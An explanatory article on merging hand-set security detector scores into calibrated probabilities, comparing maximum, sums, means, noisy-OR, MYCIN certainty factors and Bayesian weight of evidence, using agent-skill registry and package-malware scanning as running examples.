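# Combining hand-set detector scores into one calibrated risk judgment

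## What does a hand-set detector score mean, and what is a calibrated judgment?

Security and safety systems seldom base a decision on one test. A mail filter or a software registry runs many automated tests on every item, and each test that finds something contributes a number or a label. The system then combines these into one judgment about whether to let the item through, hold it for a human reviewer, or block it. Very often, the people who wrote the tests chose the scores because they seemed about right, and nobody has since counted how often a finding scored 5 or "high" turns out to be an attack.

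ClawHub is a registry with this problem. It distributes skills, which are packages of instructions (sometimes with code) that tell the AI agent OpenClaw how to do a task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to each upload. VirusTotal checks the bundled files with about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser searches text and code for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that relies partly on a language model, assesses how much authority the skill claims and whether it discloses what it does. An automated reviewer called ClawScan takes the three results, adds information about where the skill came from, and issues a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

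The three scanners that feed ClawScan seldom flag the same skill. Of 67,453 skills in a May 2026 snapshot, 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner. Exactly one scanner flagged 29,153 of those, so ClawScan had to judge each of them on a positive result that the other two scanners did not support. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, while static analysis flagged fewer than 7%.

A *check* is one rule or pattern that either fires on an item or does not. A *detector* is a tool that runs one or more checks and reports a result or a score; each of ClawHub's scanners is a detector. A *check set* is a collection of checks that the same people write and maintain together. A *hand-set score* is a number that an author assigns to a check without estimating it from data. The author may mean it as *severity*, which is how bad the problem would be if the check is right, or as *confidence*,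 which is how sure the author is that the check is right when it fires.

The remaining terms describe quantities that someone can count. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, ran a trained detector over 91,949 releases from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Of these releases, 216 were malicious, so the *base rate*, the share of bad items among everything examined, was a little over 2 in 1,000. Tuned to about 1% false positives, the detector fired on 180 of the 216 malicious releases, a *detection rate* of 83%. It also fired on 781 harmless releases, so its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items on which it fires, was just under 1%.

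Despite those strong figures, *precision*, the share of flagged items that are actually bad, was only 18.7%, because PyPI had more than four hundred harmless releases for every malicious one. Loosening the threshold to 10% false positives caught 16 more malicious releases but lowered precision to 2.1%. PyPI's maintainers had already had the same problem with a malware-scanning pilot, which they introduced in 2020 and abandoned two years later because false alarms overwhelmed them.

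### Three scales in use

The OWASP Core Rule Set is an open-source set of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website. Its developers assign each rule one of four severities, and Core Rule Set's *Anomaly Scoring* lists the points for each: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. The firewall adds up the points for every rule a request matches and, by default, blocks the request if the total reaches 5. Site owners can change the point values but rarely do. In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) call the severities purely heuristic and test a model that learns the weights from data instead.

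A total on this scale depends partly on how many rules cover the type of attack. More than fifty rules cover SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web request), so a real attack easily scores 15 or 20 points. A rare protocol attack that only one rule covers scores 5 at most, so the maintainers want the threshold left at 5. Cloudflare, which offers the OWASP rules in its own firewall, uses a default threshold of 40, with 25 and 60 as alternatives. The maintainers object that such settings let attacks through.

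Sigma is a common format for detection rules that run over log data. Whoever writes a rule gives it one of five levels instead of points: informational, low, medium, high or critical.

The third scale exists because customers buy more than one tool. Corelight's Investigator product collects alerts from several sources, and *Normalized severity scores* gives the table that converts their severities to a common scale from 1 to 10. For alerts called Notices, severities 0 (the worst) to 7 become 10, 9, 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. For alerts from Suricata, an open-source network detection system, severities 1 (the worst) to 4 become 8, 6, 3 and 2. Investigator's own machine-learning alerts are already scored from 1 to 10. The worst Suricata alert therefore starts at 8, the same score as a Notice of severity 2, although a later review can raise it.

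### What goes into the number

Sigma's severity levels combine confidence with importance. The *Rule Creation Guide* states that critical rules "should never trigger a false positive and be of high relevance". It also ties the levels to the attention an alert should get. Low and medium rules belong in a list or bar chart, while high and critical rules should trigger a dedicated alert. If the signs of something devastating can also have innocent explanations, a rule that detects them can't be critical. It has to go at a lower level, alongside rules for things that are certain but trivial, and someone who later sees only "medium" can't tell the two apart.

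Users of Sigma rules interpret the levels differently. The ASGARD Manual's *Sigma* chapter advises administrators to enable the critical rules first, then the high ones, and never to enable the medium ones in bulk, in effect treating the level as a forecast of false alarms. TeskaLabs' *Severity* page converts the same five levels to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and defines the result as the damage an event could cause if it is real.

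Other vendors also define severity differently, sometimes within their own documentation. Elastic's *rule settings reference* uses critical severity as a statement about probability, meaning that a security incident has very probably occurred, while its *configure rule severity* uses the same term for a severe condition that calls for immediate action. Sublime Security's *Rule Severity* explicitly combines the two ideas, defining severity as "confidence-weighted impact".

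Splunk's software collects and searches security logs. According to Splunk's *How are risk score calculated for RBA* (RBA is risk-based alerting), the person who writes a detection judges its impact and its confidence, each from 0 to 100, and the risk score is the product divided by 100. For example, a detection for a PowerShell download command with impact 80 and confidence 70 scores 56. One reason to multiply is that if the confidence were a true probability, the product would be an expected loss, which is a sensible way to order a queue. But nobody can recover the probability from the product alone, since a detection with impact 56 and confidence 100 also scores 56. *SkillAudit* (2026), a system for assessing agent skills, keeps its inputs separate until it computes the final safety score. For each finding, it records a severity (worth a penalty of 15, 10 or 5), the scanner's confidence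 that the problem exists, and the likelihood that someone could exploit it.

A detector score can also look like a verdict even when it includes no measure of confidence. SkillSpector's score averages 22.1 on skills that ClawScan labelled clean and 59.3 on those it labelled suspicious, so the score carries information, though some of that gap may be circular because ClawScan receives SkillSpector's output before assigning a label. Yet Koc and colleagues describe a clean skill that scored 100. It openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the session the user is already logged into. The score reflects how much the skill could reach, and 100 may be fair for that purpose, but it would be absurd as a probability of malice.

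The same goes for the Skill Agentic Risk Score, for which a language model rates five aspects of a skill from 0 to 3, including how irreversible its actions are and how far damage could spread. The formula in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) weights the five ratings by 2 or 1.5, adds them and divides by 2.7. The result runs from 0 to 10 and is meant to be directly comparable with CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. *SkillVetBench* (2026) uses the same score, mainly for ranking, and describes the weights as "a design choice, not a fitted parameter". Ranking seems the right use, because dividing by 2.7 gives the two scales the same range but doesn't make a 7 on one as bad as a 7 on the other.

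The same number from two tools may therefore mean very different things. A 4 in the Core Rule Set is an error, one step below the top. Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, uses levels from 0 to 16, and its *Rules classification* defines a 4 as a low-priority fault such as a bad configuration and a 2 as having no security relevance. Corelight's conversion handles the different ranges and directions, but the differences in meaning are harder to reconcile. Emerging Threats' *Rules Severities*, which explains the levels in a widely used set of network rules, reserves critical for activity suggesting that a machine is probably already compromised, and major for an active attempt to compromise one. Those levels track how far an attack has progressed. To know whether such a critical alert deserves the same 8 as a given Notice, someone would have to count the outcomes that follow each.

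### Ranking well and stating the right probability

Discrimination and calibration are separate qualities of a score. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks bad items above harmless ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives many packages a 10% chance of being bad, about 10% of them should turn out to be bad. Testing this requires many packages, since each one is either bad or not.

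Neither property brings the other with it. Take 10,000 packages, of which 10 are bad, and two extreme scores.

| Score | Value for the 10 bad packages | Value for the 9,990 harmless ones | AUROC | Are the probabilities right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, wrong probabilities | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No: none of the packages given 50% is bad |
| Always the base rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | Yes: 0.1% of the packages given 0.1% are bad |

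If we treated the first score as a probability and added it up over all the packages, we would expect about 5,000 bad ones, but there are only ten. The first score is still much more useful than the second, because a reviewer who starts with the highest scores finds all ten immediately, and anyone with labelled cases can replace 0.9 and 0.5 with the observed frequencies without changing the order. The second score is accurate for the collection as a whole, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which package to open, and replacing its values can't fix that.

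Researchers studying hand-set levels have mostly measured discrimination. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked the alerts in eight datasets by the level that the rule's author had chosen. The mean AUROC was 0.72, but the ranking was almost perfect on two datasets and no better than chance, or barely better, on three. For this test they converted Sigma's five levels to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Any five increasing numbers would have given the same AUROC, so the result can't show whether these values are accurate probabilities, with three out of four alerts at 0.75 being real.

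Calibration also requires a fixed definition of "bad". ClawScan called 0.3% of skills malicious and 37.8% suspicious, so a 10% chance of being malicious is far above average for a skill on that registry, while a 10% chance of deserving the label "suspicious" is well below average. A severity level isn't tied to a specific event like these, so counting outcomes can't confirm or refute it. A calibrated judgment is a probability of a stated event, for a stated population of items, that matches how often the event is found to occur.

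### Three detectors, for use throughout

Suppose a registry runs three detectors, and 1 in 1,000 of its packages is malicious. That rate is somewhat below the PyPI figure above and close to the one from *MalGuard* (2025), which found 113 confirmed malicious packages among 64,348 uploaded to PyPI in about five weeks. That count is a minimum, because reviewers looked only at packages the tool had flagged.

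| Detector | Author's confidence | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60% | 2% |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| C | 0.4 | 40% | 10% |

In each row the confidence equals the detection rate, which is an easy mistake to make. An author tries a check on a folder of known malware, sees it fire on 60% of the samples and writes down 0.6. Splunk explains confidence as how accurate the analytic is at catching the threat, which can be read as the detection rate. But confidence should be the probability that a package is bad once the check has fired, and that can't be estimated from a folder with no harmless packages. Among 100,000 packages at this registry, 100 are bad, and A fires on 60 of them. It also fires on 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,998. So only 60 of its 2,058 alarms are right, a precision of about 3% rather than the 60% the author wrote down.

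Filling in the last two columns requires labelled items of both kinds, which are slow to produce. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) did this for ClawHub's scanners. Two annotators with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing any scanner output, then settled their disagreements. When the results are weighted to the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came, the registry's language-model scanner fired on 61% of the skills that the annotators would flag and 19% of the others. Static analysis fired on 22% and 5%, and VirusTotal on 25% and 15%. Here "flag" means that a skill needs human review, which was true of about two in five skills in the pool, so these figures aren't detection rates for malware.

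People who write detectors seldom have a table like this. Often they have only the first number in each row, and they pass that number to whoever combines the scores.

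## What do the usual merging formulas assume?

Suppose all three of the registry's detectors fire on the same package, and the pipeline's operator has only the scores their authors set by hand: 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The five formulas commonly used to merge such scores give results ranging from 0.49 to 1 for this package.

| Formula | A, B and C fire | Only A fires | Nine weak checks fire, then a tenth |
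|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum: the largest s | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10, then 0.10 |
| Capped sum: s1 + s2 + …, but at most 1 | 1 (from 1.5) | 0.6 | 0.90, then 1 |
| Weighted mean: (w1s1 + w2s2 + …) / (w1 + w2 + …), here with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09, then 0.10 |
| Geometric mean: the nth root of s1 × s2 × … × sn | 0.49 | 0 | 0, then 0.10 |
| Noisy-OR: 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)… | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.61, then 0.65 |

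Here s is a check's score, w is its weight, and a silent check counts as 0. The last column shows a separate case with ten checks, each scored 0.1.

A pipeline can also leave checks that found nothing out of a mean. If only A reports a finding, the result is then 0.6 under either mean, but one more finding can lower it. If a fourth check scores 0.1 alongside A, B and C, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An attacker who knew this could trigger trivial findings to lower the combined score of a serious one.

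### The maximum and the capped sum

Taking the maximum suits findings that overlap so much that the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, proposes it for deciding which software flaws to patch first. Its composite score is the larger of two probabilities, or 1 if the flaw is on a list of those known to have been exploited. The first, EPSS, is a public forecast of the chance that someone will be seen exploiting the flaw in the next 30 days. The second, LEV, estimates the chance that this has already happened.

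EPSS and LEV describe different events. For several events, the maximum of their chances is a lower bound on the chance that at least one happens. The sum, capped at 100%, is an upper bound because it counts overlaps more than once. Noisy-OR gives the exact chance if the events are independent. For example, if three events have chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, the chance that at least one happens is between 60% and 100%, and it is 88% if they are independent. These results assume that each score is the chance of a definite event, which a hand-set score usually isn't.

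With a plain sum, a tenth weak finding counts as much as the first. The Core Rule Set works this way, and by default three matches at its lowest level are enough to block a request.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, limit this pile-up. Their scanner runs an agent skill in a sandbox and looks for dangerous patterns of behaviour. Each pattern starts with a score of 40, 70 or 100, which the scanner adjusts for the quality of the evidence. The total is the highest pattern score, plus a tenth of the sum of the others, plus a bonus of up to 15 for independent groups of evidence, with a cap of 100. Before the bonus, patterns scoring 60, 50 and 40 total 69, and ten patterns scoring 10 each total 19. Truong-Le and colleagues describe the result as a heuristic summary, not a calibrated probability. They haven't tested how much their results depend on the one-tenth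 weight or the bonus.

### The two means

Averaging makes sense when the checks are repeated measurements of the same thing, but less so when each check looks for a different kind of attack. In that case, a package that contains one attack will pass most of the checks, and each pass lowers the average.

*SkillSieve* (2026) has this problem. It has a language model answer four questions about a skill, each with a risk score from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.35 for instructions that don't match the stated purpose, 0.25 for unjustified permissions, 0.25 for covert behaviour and 0.15 for inconsistencies between files. A skill goes on to the next stage of review if the weighted mean reaches 0.4, which no single answer can achieve on its own. A skill that scores 1 for covert behaviour and 0 on the other three questions has a weighted mean of 0.25, so it goes no further.

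The Skill Agentic Risk Score works similarly. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* counts scores up to 3.9 as benign. That includes a skill with the worst possible rating for how far damage could spread and 0 for everything else, which scores 2.2. *SkillTester* (2026) averages the pass rates on three groups of security tests with equal weight. A skill that passes every test in two groups but only 40% of the tests on protecting sensitive data scores 80, just enough for "Caution" instead of "Risky".

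If the weights are fixed and every detector reports, a weighted sum ranks items exactly as a weighted mean does. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum to scan the document collections that language models search, looking for planted documents that turn up in the results for suspiciously many queries. The default weights are 1.0 for the main frequency test, 0.5 for each of two tests aimed at narrower attacks, 0.3 for how widely the queries range and 0.2 for whether the document keeps turning up when the queries change slightly. The weights add up to 2.5, but dividing by 2.5 would not change any verdicts, because the tool assigns them by rank. The top 1% of documents are high risk and the next 1% are medium. This avoids interpreting the scores themselves, but it also labels about 1% of documents as high risk in a collection that nobody has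 tampered with.

The geometric mean is for findings that must all be present. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model's internal activity for signs of particular elements, such as writing content for a user or telling someone to click a link. A rule fires when its required elements occur together. To give the rule a score that operators can adjust, *GAVEL* takes the geometric mean of the elements' estimated probabilities. If two elements have probability 0.9 and a third has 0.01, the score is 0.20, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.60. A plain product shrinks with every factor, so taking the root keeps rules with many elements comparable with shorter ones.

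That makes sense for the parts of one rule, but it fails badly for three detectors that look for different attacks, because a zero from any one of them would clear the package. The 0.49 in the running example also has no natural meaning. If the scores are detection rates and the detectors are independent, the product of the scores, 0.12, is the chance that all three fire on a bad package. The 0.49 is the cube root of that chance, which isn't the probability of any event.

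### What 0.88 measures

Noisy-OR multiplies the doubt left by each finding, which is one minus its score. A, B and C leave 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 (matching the product above only by coincidence), so the combined score is 0.88. Each new finding removes a share of the remaining doubt, so the score can only rise. A check that finds nothing leaves it unchanged. Weak findings still accumulate, though more slowly than in a sum. Twenty checks scored 0.1 reach the same 0.88 as A, B and C together.

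*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses the formula to track the risk attached to each user, device and service in a simulated company network. A new signal raises the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where the weight w is the signal's score s, reduced according to how often its rule fires. Canale recommends w = s / (1 + f/10), where f is the number of firings per day, so a rule scored 0.6 counts as 0.3 if it fires ten times a day and as 0.06 if it fires ninety times. Because attacks are rare, most firings of a busy rule are false alarms, so the discount roughly substitutes for the false positive rate, which the original score leaves out. Canale reports that the discount cut false positives tenfold without losing attacks. Risk also halves every six hours, so a period without signals lowers it, but by the same amount whichever checks stayed silent.

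There are cases where noisy-OR gives a genuine probability, and LEV is one of them. As the security company Greenbone explains, the equation multiplies the chances that nobody exploited a flaw in each successive period and subtracts the product from 1. Twelve periods with a 5% chance each give 46%. Every input is the chance of exploitation during some stretch of time, so the output is the chance of exploitation at least once, provided the inputs are right and the periods are independent. (EPSS scores are known to be too low for flaws that someone has already exploited, and Mell and Spring don't yet know LEV's margin of error.)

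Each of the registry's scores is a detection rate, the chance that a detector fires on a bad package. If the detectors fire independently on bad packages, 0.88 is the chance that at least one fires on a bad package, so about 88 of the registry's 100 bad packages per 100,000 will set off an alarm. That helps when choosing detectors, but a reviewer with a flagged package needs to know the chance that the package is bad, given the alarms.

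The 0.88 doesn't depend on the false positive rates. Applying the same formula to those rates gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.16, so about 16% of harmless packages set off at least one detector. If the detectors fired on every harmless package, the alarms would be nearly worthless, but the merged score would still be 0.88.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

The same formula was central to MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended drugs. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), by two of MYCIN's developers, describes how the team chose it. The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules said that a set of observations "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion, and the team needed numbers for such phrases. It first tried probabilities, then settled on *certainty factors*. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for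 how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. Two positive factors combine as CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1), which is equivalent to noisy-OR. For our detectors, the belief goes from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.88.

Most of the factors were expert judgments that mixed probability with other considerations. For example, the experts gave extra weight to a rule that pointed to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, because the infection is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. That rule's factor therefore reflected severity as well as probability. A factor of 0.2 could also mean either a definite but small rise in belief or a rule that its author didn't much trust. The factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, and MYCIN ignored any conclusion whose combined factor was not above 0.2.

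In 1976 the cutoff led to an argument over the question of the tenth weak check. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules and gave some of them factors as low as 0.05 and 0.1, expecting many small clues to add up. MYCIN ignores a conclusion supported by two rules at 0.1, which combine to 0.19, but acts on it when a third rule raises the total to 0.27. Bill Clancey objected that nobody can weigh such a small clue without knowing which others will come with it, and that some combinations would make a doctor question the record instead of becoming more confident. Yu answered that the clues were independent.

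The team knew that the combined factor climbs quickly towards 1 however weak the individual rules are. They considered damping the formula but never did, because the problem never became serious in MYCIN. Clancey's analysis suggests that one reason was that often only a single rule supported a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. A registry that runs dozens of checks on every package can't assume that only one of them will flag it.

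The result also depended on how an author divided knowledge into rules. A single rule that fires if any of three signs is present uses the maximum of their factors. If the same knowledge is written as three separate rules, each with a factor of 0.5, the result is 0.875 instead of 0.5 when all three signs are present. Buchanan and Shortliffe doubted that this mattered much in practice, but anyone who writes detection rules makes the same choice, and splitting one broad pattern into three narrow ones raises the merged score without adding evidence.

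### Heckerman's reading

MYCIN's designers defined certainty factors in terms of probability. If evidence raises the probability of a conclusion from p to q, the factor is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If evidence lowers it, the factor is (q − p)/p. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition contradicts the combining rule.

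The combining rule gives the same result in whatever order the evidence arrives, as it should, but the definition can give different results. Heckerman takes a conclusion with a probability of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls by half to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

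Heckerman kept the combining rule and changed the definition. His version uses the *likelihood ratio*, written λ, which for a detector is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. It measures how much more often the detector fires on bad items than on harmless ones. For evidence in favour, where λ is at least 1, the new definition is

CF = (λ − 1)/λ = 1 − 1/λ.

This means that 1 − CF equals 1/λ. Noisy-OR multiplies the values of 1 − CF, which gives 1/(λ1 × λ2), so the combined likelihood ratio is λ1 × λ2. Probability theory gives the same result when the checks are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among bad items, and separately among harmless ones, whether one check fires doesn't change the probability that another does.

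On this reading, the registry's 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 stand for likelihood ratios of 2.5, 2 and about 1.7. Their product is about 8.3, which gives a merged score of 1 − 1/8.3, or 0.88. That score means this combination of alarms is about 8.3 times as common among bad packages as among harmless ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the package still has less than a 1% chance of being bad.

The detectors are actually much better than this, because their authors didn't supply certainty factors in Heckerman's sense:

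| Detector | Score the author gave | Likelihood ratio that score implies | Measured likelihood ratio | Certainty factor from the measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2.5 | 30 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4 | 0.75 |

MYCIN's original definition would give A a third factor. A's alarm raises the chance that a package is bad from 0.1% to about 3%, which removes only about 3% of the doubt, so the factor is 0.03. The same detector could therefore get 0.03, 0.6 or 0.97, depending on what the author takes the factor to measure.

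MYCIN's experts faced the same ambiguity. Interviewers asked them questions such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the conclusion, and Heckerman reports that the experts' answers roughly meant the probability of the conclusion given the evidence. He suggests asking instead how likely the conclusion would be now if it had been a 50–50 proposition beforehand. For detector A the right answer is 97%, since 30 out of every 31 alarms would be correct if half of all packages were bad. An author can answer that question without knowing the registry's base rate, but only by thinking about harmless packages as well as malware, which may not come easily. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, cites evidence that people are most comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause. Doctors would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often the symptom means the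 disease, and the equivalent estimate for a detector is its detection rate.

A check's silence needs its own factor. A stays silent on 40% of bad packages and 98% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.41. For ratios below 1, Heckerman defines the factor as CF = λ − 1, so A's silence should have a factor of −0.59. Heckerman points out that MYCIN implicitly set the factor for silence to 0 in every rule. Noisy-OR does the same when it skips silent checks, so passing A and B does not lower the score of a package that sets off only C.

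Heckerman's definition is one of infinitely many ways to fit likelihood ratios on a scale from −1 to 1, each with its own combining formula. Most of these formulas look different from MYCIN's, and Heckerman describes a family of them that approaches taking the maximum. So the maximum and noisy-OR can come close to describing the same evidence on different scales. Someone who picks a formula without knowing which scale the people who set the scores had in mind is guessing at what the scores mean.

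### Are uncertain rules modular?

All five formulas are appealing because an author can write a check, give it a number and leave the rest to the formula. Rules of logic are modular enough to allow this. If two lines are parallel, they don't meet, however we found out that they are parallel and whatever else we know. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argue that uncertain rules are much less modular.

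Their simplest example has three jars of jelly beans. One holds a black bean and a white one, one holds two white beans, and one holds two black beans. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw beans one at a time, putting each back. If the first bean is black, you are as likely to have the mixed jar as you were before, so the factor for "black" should be about 0. But if you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar. The factor should then be 1, so no single number is right in both cases.

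In malware, the combination of actions often matters more than any single action. Downloading a file is ordinary, and so is running a program, but a skill that downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it deserves a closer look. Truong-Le and colleagues' scanner looks for that sequence as a separate pattern. Heckerman and Horvitz agree that a separate rule for each combination can work, but the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of clues.

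New evidence can also explain old evidence away. In another of their examples, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Driving home, he hears on the radio about an earthquake, which could have set it off. He is now surer that the alarm sounded, but less worried about burglars. An "if alarm, then burglary" rule with a fixed factor can't produce that result.

The most common problem in a security pipeline is probably repeated evidence. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman describes radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl. If all the reports come from the same source, they amount to one report, but the combining rule counts each of them in full. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found that two detectors, SAP_DT and SAP_RF, extract identical features from a package and almost never disagree. If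 each scored 0.6, noisy-OR would give 0.84 for what is practically a single finding.

MYCIN's designers adopted certainty factors partly to avoid the independence assumptions in the probabilistic programs of the time, but Heckerman's analysis shows that their own assumptions were at least as strong. Their rule requires pieces of evidence to be independent both when a conclusion is true and when it is false, which is essentially impossible with three or more competing diagnoses. A registry that classifies packages only as bad or harmless avoids that impossibility, but the assumption is still doubtful. Bad packages include password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. Two checks aimed at password stealers will tend to fire together on the stealers and stay silent together on the miners, so they aren't independent among bad packages as a whole.

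The defence of certainty factors is that they made MYCIN possible. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo that set out five alternatives and favoured one that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred a "one-number calculus" to a sounder method that would have required two or more estimates per rule. Heckerman accepts that MYCIN did as well as experts even though it broke several of the conditions he had derived. A later test found that rounding the factors fairly coarsely seldom changed the recommended treatment.

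I find this defence convincing for MYCIN but not for a package registry. One antibiotic often covers many organisms, so MYCIN could misidentify the organism and still recommend the right drug. A pipeline that blocks everything above a fixed score has no such protection.

*From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe later co-wrote with Heckerman, discusses the model's limits and recommends belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain things depend on one another, usually with arrows from causes to effects. Without further assumptions, these networks need a probability for every combination of an effect's causes. That means four for an alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off, and 1,024 for an effect with ten possible causes. Noisy-OR is still used in these networks to reduce that number. If each cause has its own independent chance of producing the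 effect, ten probabilities are enough for ten causes. The formula now goes from cause to effect, so a detection rate of 0.6 is a valid input, but inferring the cause from an alarm still requires the false positive rate and the base rate.

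## How do evidence strength and the base rate combine into a probability?

The measured likelihood ratios of detectors A, B and C are 30, 10 and 4. Bayes' rule combines them with the base rate to give the probability that a package is bad.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let E stand for some evidence about a package, such as an alarm from A. The share of all packages that are bad and show E is P(bad) × P(E | bad), where the vertical bar means "given". The share that are harmless and show E is P(harmless) × P(E | harmless). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a package showing E is bad:

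P(bad | E) / P(harmless | E) = [P(bad) / P(harmless)] × [P(E | bad) / P(E | harmless)].

Multiplying the *prior odds*, which come from the base rate, by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A's alarm multiplies them by 30, which gives odds of 30 to 999, or a probability of 2.9%. That matches the precision we got earlier by counting A's alarms. If B and C fire as well, the three ratios multiply to 1,200, so the odds become 1,200 to 999 and the probability is 55%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the detectors are independent among bad packages and, separately, among harmless ones.

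Counting gives the same answer. Of a million packages, 1,000 are bad, and all three detectors fire on 12% of those, or 120. All three also fire on about 100 of the 999,000 harmless packages. So 120 of the about 220 packages with three alarms are bad.

The same three alarms mean a package has a 99% chance of being bad at a registry where 1 package in 10 is bad, but a 1.2% chance where 1 in 100,000 is. The noisy-OR score is 0.88 at all three registries because its formula doesn't include the base rate.

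### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*. *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule as initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds. Turing had used the ratio in 1941 without mentioning Bayes, and he answered "I suppose so" when Good pointed out that it was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem.

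Turing named the unit of evidence the *ban* after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' recording sheets were printed. One ban multiplies the odds by 10, and a *deciban*, a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 5/4. Good considered the deciban roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

In decibans, the running example is a short sum:

| | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
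| Prior odds at 1 in 1,000 | 1/999 | −30.0 |
| A fires | 30 | +14.8 |
| B fires | 10 | +10.0 |
| C fires | 4 | +6.0 |
| Posterior odds | 1.2 | +0.8 |

This points system is much like the Core Rule Set's, but its points have a definite meaning. A is worth about 15 points, B 10 and C 6, and a package needs 30 points to be as likely bad as harmless. It needs fewer than 10 at the registry where 1 package in 10 is bad, and 50 where 1 in 100,000 is. If the checks keep the same detection and false positive rates at a new registry, their points can stay the same, but the total needed changes with the proportion of bad packages.

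Choosing the prior can be the hardest part. In Good's example of a criminal trial, the initial probability of guilt is far smaller if the accused is a random person in the world than if we already know that the accused lives in the village where the crime took place. A registry can similarly start from the base rate for all uploads or the (probably higher) rate for uploads from accounts created yesterday. Either works if the detectors' rates are measured on the same group of packages. But a registry that starts from the rate for new accounts would count the account's age twice if it also added points for a check that fires on new accounts.

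### When a check stays silent

The calculation for three alarms is complete because every detector fired. If only A fires, the calculation must also include the silence of B and C. B stays silent on 50% of bad packages and 95% of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.53. For C, the figures are 60% and 90%, a ratio of 0.67. Multiplying A's ratio of 30 by both gives 10.5, which lowers the probability that the package is bad from 2.9% to about 1%.

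The table gives all eight possible results for 100,000 packages, of which 100 are bad.

| Detectors that fire | Bad packages | Harmless packages | Chance of being bad | Noisy-OR of the authors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 10 | 55% | 0.88 |
| A and B | 18 | 90 | 17% | 0.80 |
| A and C | 12 | 190 | 5.9% | 0.76 |
| B and C | 8 | 490 | 1.6% | 0.70 |
| A | 18 | 1,708 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
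| B | 12 | 4,406 | 0.27% | 0.50 |
| C | 8 | 9,301 | 0.09% | 0.40 |
| None | 12 | 83,706 | 0.01% | 0 |

A package that only C flags is slightly less likely to be bad than an unscanned package (0.09% against 0.1%), because C's alarm is weak evidence and passing A and B outweighs it. Noisy-OR still puts all eight results in the right order here, so it would work well for sorting a review queue. But its values are far too high as probabilities, and the results it scores at 0.88 and 0.80 differ threefold in risk.

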